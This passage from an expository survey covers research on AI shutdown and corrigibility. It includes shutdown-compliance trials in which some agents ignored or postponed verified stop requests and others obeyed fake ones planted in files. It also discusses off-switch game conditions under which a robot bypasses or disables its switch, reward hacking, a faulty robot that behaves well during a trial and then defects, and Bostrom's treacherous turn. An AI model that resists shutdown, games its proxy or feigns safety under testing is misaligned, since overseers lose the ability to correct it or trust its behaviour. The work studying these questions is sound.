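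Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published a much larger test in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop partway through, and observed how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

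Some models confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and kept working anyway. Moonshot's Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed shutdown because it had finished the task but not submitted the work. This is a mild form of the resistance Omohundro predicted for the chess robot. But such behavior was rare, whereas the agents in the theorems would resist whenever doing so served their goals. The trials also began with the request, so they could not show whether a model would act earlier to avoid receiving one.

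Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake request in a file or database the agent was reading. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
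| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models couldn't verify who was asking, some of those that most readily obeyed real requests to stop were also the easiest for an impostor to stop. Anthropic's Fable 5 was hard to fool but ignored nearly a quarter of the real requests. When it could verify who was asking, it complied with all of them on these tasks.

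## Does uncertainty about human wishes make an AI accept the off switch?

The agents in the shutdown theorems are certain of their goals, and the designer has to keep them from resisting shutdown despite that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, proposes to remove the certainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A person reaching for the off switch gives the machine some of that information, so it has a reason not to prevent it.

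Models built on these principles are called assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine share the person's payoff, but the machine doesn't know what that payoff is. Neth (2025) writes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), treats the off-switch result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

### The off-switch game

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, devised, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. $U$ may be negative, and the robot has only probabilities for it. It can do one of three things:

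- act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields $U$;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

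Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is at least 0 and at least the average of $U$. If the robot thinks $U$ might be positive and might be negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

Russell's example is a robot deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average. The robot would therefore give up as much as 8 to repair a broken off switch, whereas the compensated agents of Soares and colleagues would give up nothing.

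The switch is valuable to the robot only because Alice's decision depends on $U$. If lightning might switch the robot off at random, waiting for it would never be better than both of the other options.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a simple way to include bad decisions, which is to let the human make the wrong choice with some probability. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and -10 otherwise, and the human errs with probability $e$ in either case. Then

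$$\text{deferring} = 10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10p - 10e, \qquad \text{acting} = 20p - 10.$$

Deferring beats acting only if $e < 1-p$. Here $1-p$ is the chance that acting without asking would be a mistake, so the robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than it expects to be.

At $p = 0.6$, the robot defers to a human who errs up to 40% of the time. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 and acting is worth 2. At $p = 0.99$, the robot defers only if the human errs no more than 1% of the time. With the same 10% error rate, deferring is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.8, so the robot bypasses the switch.

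A machine that keeps learning about people will tend to move from the first case to the second even if nobody changes its goal, because its confidence rises with the evidence while the human's error rate stays about the same. Even a perfect human becomes less useful to it, because at $p = 0.99$ asking gains only 0.1, and a small delay could outweigh that gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

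Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved a similar result for a robot that receives a series of orders. The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it learns what they want and eventually obeys only the orders that are right. In the simulations, obedience fell over time while the human's payoff rose. Less obedience is an improvement if the robot has learned correctly. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. But a robot that is confident in a mistaken view of what the human wants will also ignore orders.

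Some uncertainty may remain however long the robot watches. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an action that suits two goals can leave a robot unsure which one the person has. Designers could also make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

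### What is at stake

The limit of $1-p$ depends on the possible gain and loss being equal. In general, let $G$ be the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is, and $L$ the probability that it is bad times the average loss. The same calculation gives

$$e < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Neth's version of the hotel example shows how strict this can be. The hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from -10 to 90, so the robot is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5, so the robot stops deferring once it thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading. Her answer could be misleading because she misheard the question, lied, or was wrong about what she wants.

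Whether the robot defers also depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. In Wängberg and colleagues' model, the human can have different error rates for good and bad actions. If the human never blocks a good action, deferring is at least as good as acting, however many bad actions the human allows. A confident robot bypasses the switch because the human might block a good action, so a cautious overseer who presses the switch whenever in doubt gives the robot more reason to disable it.

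### When the robot's model is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the robot is right about which preferences the human might have. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption. ("CIRL" is the name for the assistance games that the off-switch game came from.) In Carey's example, a safe option is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50. The human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, which makes the robot believe the risky option is worth 2 or 54.

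The faulty robot can learn from the human's orders which of the two cases it is in, but it prefers the risky option in both. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No strategy can make up for this, because the human never gains more than 2 in the other games.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot treats the command as one more piece of evidence. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to it, the human can order the safe option, shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, and gain 0.9 per game on average. But if a faulty robot can find a route on which the command doesn't work, it will take that route. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that still works when the rest of the program is wrong, and thinks an assistance game could include one. But the robot must also have no incentive to get rid of the module, which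 brings back the problem Soares and colleagues couldn't solve.

A subtler error than a wrong sign can also make a robot disobey. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than one that obeys blindly. Suppose a robot knows of two features and scores three actions as -1, 0 and 1 on both. The middle action could easily be shutting down. No weighting of the two features makes that action the single best, so the robot won't choose it even when ordered to.

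Milli and colleagues suggest giving robots too many features rather than too few, since irrelevant ones make them more obedient. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first few orders, checks whether its model fits them, and goes on obeying if it doesn't. This test detects missing features, but Carey describes a robot that would pass a test of this kind and still be dangerous. The robot gives a good action and a bad one the same label, so it can't tell them apart. Its predictions look perfect while the human repeatedly chooses the good action, but after the trial period it takes the bad one every time.

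### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. That is a strange assumption to make about a superintelligence. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human perfectly rational but let each side have private information. In their main example, an AI has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

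| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| User has version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. If the AI instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 7/4. Under the best policy, the AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

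Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, and if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these cases, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks a user who knows only the first digit of the version number, but sometimes acts alone when the user knows the full number. Letting the AI send messages can also make it defer less. In one construction, a single additional message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can again always defer without loss, but a superintelligence may observe far more than a person could take in.

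The AI's policy in these cases is by assumption the best one for the human, so they are not failures in the usual sense. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may not capture everything people want. Someone might prefer to keep the final say even if some files are deleted as a result, and the game's payoffs don't include that preference.

### Why a robot might not want to know

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts that AIs will meet either condition. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it could be misleading, and people might want AIs to be cautious in this way. Revising probabilities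 exactly also takes too much computation in general, and another worst-case result shows that any chance of revising them incorrectly makes refusing information the better choice in some situation.

Neth's point about deferring and learning is more damaging. A robot that defers has to do what Alice says. In the second hotel example, if the robot thinks her answer has a 2% chance of being misleading, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to her and then deciding for itself is worth exactly 40, because it will book the hotel whatever she says. The robot may therefore value information as Good's theorem requires and still ignore her answer.

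### What the defenders can say

One reply is that a robot that overrides a mistaken human is doing what it should. Neth accepts this if the robot's initial beliefs about human preferences are reasonable. But the robot was made uncertain because nobody could write down the right goal, and writing down the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard.

A better reply appeals to the stakes. Thorstad, who treats a shutdown request as evidence of harm, expects many agents to heed it because a catastrophe would be so bad. The formula supports this. Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure that an action is worth 10, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is worth −1,000. It will defer to a human who errs up to 9% of the time, whereas the limit would be 0.1% if the possible gain and loss were equal. So the incentive to defer can be strongest where people need it most, as long as the robot recognizes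 the possible disaster. Carey's faulty robot doesn't, because it has recorded the disaster as a benefit. Neth borrows another case from Russell, in which an AI stops climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange, and has little reason to ask first if it is confident that people won't mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that even a robot that knew human preferences exactly could benefit from an off switch, because people may know facts about the world that it lacks. This argument helps with present systems, but a superintelligence would lack fewer of the facts people know.

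The off-switch game refutes the claim that any capable machine with a goal will resist being switched off. Even Clark accepts that the incentive to weaken human control reverses for an agent that is uncertain of its goal, provided that its confidence matches its accuracy and people are rational. The optimists' own claim held under narrower conditions: the AI's model must include what people care about, and people must be reliable enough given the AI's confidence and the stakes. The second condition gets harder to meet as the AI learns, so uncertainty gives the most protection while the AI still has a lot to find out from people. Nayebi's ranked objectives avoid this dependence on uncertainty by making deference a goal in itself.

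### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, drop the uncertainty about preferences. They take an AI whose behaviour is already fixed and add a trainable layer that chooses at each step whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

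In the main version, both sides receive the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. By construction, anything that raises the AI's reward also raises the human's. Overman and Bayati also prove a less obvious result for games in which the rewards differ but a single shared function tracks what each side gains by changing its own policy. If the human gets no separate benefit from being asked, the AI can never gain by switching from asking to playing when the switch lowers the human's reward.

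Overman and Bayati tested the shared-reward version on a grid where an AI had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it. The simulated human could recognize immediate danger but didn't know the way, and corrected the AI by choosing a safe move at random. An unsafe move carried a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, so a correction was worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than about 0.4%. After training, the AI asked near the lava, acted without asking elsewhere, and reached the goal without touching the lava. They also report fewer safety violations in tests with language models using software tools, though a second language model played the human.

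This deference doesn't fade as the AI learns about human preferences, because it comes from the penalty. But the guarantee weakens quickly if the AI's and the human's rewards differ. If each can depart from a common reward by up to 0.1 per step, and future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the bound allows the AI's switch from asking to playing to lower the human's total reward by as much as 40, nearly as much as stepping in the lava would. The game also gives people no way to intervene when the AI chooses to play, so their safety depends on whether it has learned to ask. What it learns depends on somebody's list of unsafe actions, so it has no reason to ask about a danger the list leaves out.

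## Does a slightly wrong goal end in disaster, and can the right goal be learned?

Any goal that people write down, such as a list of unsafe actions, may be incomplete. Pessimists claim that a powerful enough system optimizing any imperfect goal will destroy whatever the goal leaves out. The traditional example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too.

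This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Such a measure might only be useless, but the pessimists claim it becomes disastrous.

### When a goal leaves something out

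In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that a person values. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so at some point raising one means lowering another. A robot maximizes the proxy it is given, which depends on only some of the attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and revenue and engagement each start at 1 while diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a utility of 16. The proxy is revenue plus engagement.

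At first the designers gain. If the robot trades the attributes off evenly, all four reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is then only 10 and can go higher, so the robot continues. It stops when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, worse than at the start.

The robot drives the omitted attributes to their minimum because, as long as one of them is above it, lowering that attribute frees resources for the proxy. How bad the result is depends on how low the minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if it is low enough, the final utility will be below any level $u$ you care to name:

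1. Take all the possible states of the world with a utility of at least $u$. Among these, find the one with the highest proxy score.
2. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.
3. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a utility of at least $u$, so its own utility must be below $u$.
4. A robot that keeps optimizing eventually passes the best score from step 1. From then on, utility is below $u$.

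Step 1 requires a best state of the world to exist. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is plausible, since most good things add less benefit the more of them people have.

The other premises are more restrictive. The proxy must ignore an attribute completely, that attribute must compete with the proxy for resources, its minimum must be very low, and nobody may correct the proxy along the way. The first of these matters for the claim about *slightly* wrong goals, because it means the theorem doesn't cover a proxy that includes every attribute but weights some of them wrongly. If the proxy in the example included all four attributes but gave revenue 10% too much weight, the robot would end with a total of 19.98 out of 20. If it gave diversity and well-being only a fifth of their proper weight, the total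 would be 16.6, still better than at the start. However, a goal that omits an attribute can still look nearly complete.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, the robot then does no harm but can't improve anything either, because all the resources are already in use and any improvement would lower diversity or well-being.

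The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes that would add the most utility if given slightly more of the shared resource. Revenue and engagement were the right choice until all four attributes reached 5, but nobody changed the proxy then. This remedy requires a robot that doesn't waste resources, because one that threw away well-being for almost no gain in revenue would do harm immediately.

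Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each update, the person gives the robot two attributes, the one that most needs more resources and the one that least needs them, and the robot holds the rest constant. The robot would first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then well-being for engagement until those were also 5, for a total of 20.

The pessimists' claim therefore held under narrower conditions, and the one a superintelligence is most likely to meet is that its goal goes uncorrected. Updates help only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its goal, which again requires corrigibility.

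### How the error is distributed

Most proxies don't ignore something completely. They measure roughly the right thing, with some error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write this as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $M$ is the proxy score, $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. Optimizing means choosing, from many candidates, the ones with the highest scores. The candidates could be plans, research papers or possible settings of a neural network.

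Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its goal value and an error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Only about one candidate in 90,000 scores 6 or higher. If a candidate scores 6, its goal value and error are each expected to be 3, because they have the same distribution. The expected goal value is only half the score, but it still rises as the score rises.

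Now give the error a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve. One such distribution has the density

$$f(\xi) = \frac{2}{\pi(1+\xi^2)^2}.$$

Its average is 0 and its variance is 1, as before, so the overall correlation between proxy and goal hasn't changed. The results for high scores are very different:

| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
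|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

If errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely comes from a goal value and an error of about 5 each, because a single value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. If errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 10 most likely comes from one huge error and is almost no evidence about the goal value. In that case, the optimizer is mostly selecting for errors once the score passes about 3.

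The expected value of the goal then falls back to 0, the average for all candidates, but not below it, so extreme optimization does no better than picking a candidate at random. That is harmless if the candidates are ordinary emails. If they are plans for rearranging the world, a random one could easily be a disaster, but the cause would be the kind of candidates being considered, not Goodhart's law.

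A heavy-tailed error alone doesn't cause this. If the goal had the same heavy tail, the symmetry argument would apply again and a score of 6 would imply an expected goal of 3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the error both follow power laws, a common type of heavy tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide to it among the highest-scoring candidates.

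They call Goodhart's law *weak* when the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the top candidates, so that further optimization is useless, and *strong* when the correlation becomes negative, so that it is harmful. When the goal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises and then levels off. With a power-law error, it rises and then drops back to its average, as in the table. In this second case, they suggest, choosing only from the top 14% may already be too selective even if the overall correlation is 0.99.

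### When the error depends on the goal

Assuming that the error is independent of the goal helps optimists most here. That assumption fails in Bostrom's example of an AI that implants electrodes to make its sponsor happy. The plan would score extremely well on any simple measure of happiness, but the score would be very misleading because the plan overrides what the sponsor wants.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal's expected value falls without limit as the score rises. The error in the score has an average of zero and the same variance whatever the goal's value, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the pessimists' original claim.

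Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence more systematically. They also add a benign form and redefine the others by what happens to the goal:

| Form | What happens as the proxy score rises |
|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades among top candidates, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
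| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

By these definitions, the normal case in the earlier example is benign and the heavy-tailed case is weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang would have called the heavy-tailed one strong. For a goal and error that are jointly normal with covariance $c$, the expected goal at a high score $m$ is about

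$$\frac{\text{Var}(G)+c}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\xi)+2c}\; m.$$

The numerator of the fraction is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. So if everything is normally distributed, a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal at the start remains useful at every score, even if its errors depend on the goal.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. For one choice of parameters, the expected goal among candidates scoring above $m$ is about $1/m^2$, or 0.01 when $m = 10$. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the expected goal fall faster as $m$ rises in this example, so the heaviness of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome.

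Developers already try to limit optimization when they train a language model against a proxy, usually by adding a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, this penalty doesn't rule out policies that earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the original model.

For example, suppose the proxy overrates one answer by a million points, and training raises the probability of that answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by about 1,000, but the other 99.9% of answers are no better than before. The usual penalty, which compares the probabilities before and after training, is only about 0.006 before weighting. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, the same penalty works, and true usefulness can grow without limit.

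### Which case is the real one?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They think the conditions for a better outcome are too narrow for real errors to meet. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, since nobody can tell in advance where it will start to do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss such limits.

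The point about not knowing where to stop is a good one. In the heavy-tailed example, the best place to stop is at a score of about 3, but you can't tell this from the scores alone. Someone who could use a slower method to check how well a few candidates meet the true goal would notice the decline, but that doesn't help if the first bad candidate does irreversible damage.

The claim that a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster by default is weaker. Like the claim that most goals favour power, it depends on how one counts the possibilities, in this case the possible errors, and no theorem settles how to count them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measuring the tails of real proxies instead.

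There is some evidence that real optimization goes too far. Clark cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the proxy score kept rising while "true" performance, as scored by another model standing in for human judgement, peaked and then declined. In a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to bad results in five of nine settings.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose designers had underestimated how much its recommendations would change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure gave the user a satisfaction of 986, while the best version gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that picking the version with the highest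 score can give a very bad result even when the measure correlates well with real satisfaction.

None of these results requires a superintelligence, and in most of them people only get a bad product. To predict a catastrophe, pessimists usually add that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would seize power to pursue it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) noted in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that nobody had rigorously established this step. Whether it holds depends on the theorems about power and on how far from human values a moderately well-trained AI would be, a question Thorstad raised.

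### Can a proxy be impossible to game?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could choose a proxy that is safe however hard anyone optimizes it. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. In other words, some improvement according to the proxy makes things worse in reality.

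Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so it is hackable. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it isn't hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because a set of rooms that scores higher on this proxy is never worth less to the owner than one that scores lower.

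That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen, while another always cleans the attic and the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99% of the time. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, by 2 to 1.99, but the owner gets 2 from the first and 2.99 from the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally, assuming that the true reward distinguishes between policies. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't help. If there are finitely many policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

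This result supports the pessimists less than it seems to, because almost every imperfect goal is hackable by this definition, including ones that nobody would worry about. That makes the claim that every imperfect proxy can be gamed nearly trivial. The definition leaves out how large the loss is and whether training would ever lead to it. Even a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable, because the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

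*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more useful definition. It assumes a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. If the cleaning robot's base policy is to clean each room half the time, its owner gets an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that optimizes the two-room proxy gives the owner at least 2, so it isn't hacking under this definition.

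*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses almost the same definition of hacking and proves that, under its assumptions, the proxies it repairs can't be hacked. This guarantees that people end up no worse off than under the base policy, which falls far short of a perfect goal but may be enough to prevent a disaster.

### Can an AI learn what people value by watching them?

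If nobody can write down a complete goal, the AI might infer it from what people do, as it does in assistance games. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values. What somebody does depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Write $R$ for a person's reward function, $p$ for their "planner", which turns values into choices with whatever biases they have, and $\pi$ for the resulting behaviour. The AI observes

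$$\pi = p(R)$$

and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

Suppose Alice can have cake or an apple with lunch, and she always takes the cake. All of these explanations fit:

| What Alice values | How she chooses | What she would want an AI to bring |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | She picks what she likes best | Cake |
| Apples | She picks what she likes least | An apple |
| Neither | She takes cake whatever she values | Either |
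| Apples, for her health | She gives in to temptation | An apple |

Watching more lunches won't help, because all four explanations predict cake every time. Watching her do other things won't help either, since each explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does. If the AI hedges by tossing a coin, it will bring the wrong lunch half the time whether she wants cake or an apple. This matches a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and others. Whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

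The same ambiguity affects the off switch. If Alice presses it, she may want the robot to stop, or she may want it to continue and have pressed the switch because she always chooses the worst option. The off-switch game avoids this by assuming that the human is rational or errs at a known rate.

Scientists face similar ambiguity all the time, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't resolve the ambiguity here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing, as in the second row of the table, turns any explanation into its opposite. That takes only two minus signs, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original.

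The empty explanation in the third row is even harder to rule out by simplicity. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour. "She does this whatever she values" adds almost nothing to that, so it is always among the simplest. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty one, but they don't prove it. Their evidence is that human judgements about rationality are detailed and inconsistent. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their values would have to quantify that effect for each kind of goods. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing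 an argument.

The standard reply is to add assumptions. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and consider them a reason not to despair. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out Alice always picking what she likes least, but it fails for systematic mistakes. If she gives in to temptation and eats cake every day, an AI that makes this assumption will conclude that she wants to eat it.

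Another option is to ask Alice. Her answer is also behaviour, and someone determined could explain it away, but few people would object to assuming that she usually means what she says. Language models are also trained on a huge number of human judgements about what counts as a mistake, so they can easily generate the explanation that Alice is giving in to temptation. Relying on those judgements is itself a normative assumption, as the theorem requires.

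The claim that behaviour alone can't reveal values held up when formalized, and its proof assumes very little. The broader claim that an AI can't learn human values doesn't follow from it. Choosing assumptions that are right in unusual cases remains difficult, especially where people disagree, because observation can't show that an AI has chosen the wrong ones.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

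Suppose everyone is perfectly rational and willing to explain what they want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication they would still need. There are $M$ objectives and $N$ agents, some human and some AI. For each objective, every pair of agents must, with high probability, end up with estimates of its value that differ by no more than $\varepsilon$. Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange is at least of the order of

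$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

More computing power can't reduce this, because the limit is on information. Nayebi calls it a "no free lunch" principle and concludes that encoding all human values is intractable.

The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion by itself. With 10,000 objectives, 100 agents and estimates that agree to within a thousandth, it gives about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, ignoring a constant factor. The number of bits becomes impossibly large only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if people need a separate objective for every possible state of the world.

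Nayebi also has a stronger bound for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first reconcile their initial beliefs in a particular way and no message changes anyone's beliefs too sharply. The bound includes a term proportional to the number of states an objective can depend on. A world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ states, so the amount of communication required really would be prohibitive. Nayebi proves that the agents can always agree eventually, though the communication this takes also grows with the number of states.

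Both bounds are worst-case results, so they show that some combinations of objectives and initial beliefs are this hard to agree on, but not that human values are. A rule such as "never drive through a red light" covers countless states, and people can agree on it without discussing each one. Even if people and AIs all agree on an objective, it could still leave out something important.

Real agents have limited computing power and can examine only a sample of situations. Nayebi argues that in a large enough world this makes reward hacking inevitable somewhere, because the sample will miss rare situations where mistakes do great harm. If a disaster can happen in one situation in a million, a random sample of 100,000 situations will miss it about 90% of the time. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small number of objectives and concentrating oversight on the most dangerous situations,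 which requires people to know in advance which situations those are.

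## Can testing show that an AI is not merely pretending to be safe?

People who can't be sure they have given an AI the right goal can still test it in a sandbox before releasing it. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) calls this the "empirical testing" objection to predictions of disaster. The sandbox would need to recreate real situations.

Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a sandbox doesn't show that an AI is safe, because an AI that plans to turn on people once it is strong enough will behave well there too. He calls this the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* also describes stranger versions. In one, an AI malfunctions in a reassuring way and lets its makers shut it down, because it expects them to draw the wrong lesson and trust a successor with a similar goal. A turn can also happen without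 pretence. An AI whose goal is to please its sponsor may pass every test because it hasn't yet thought of stimulating the sponsor's brain with electrodes.

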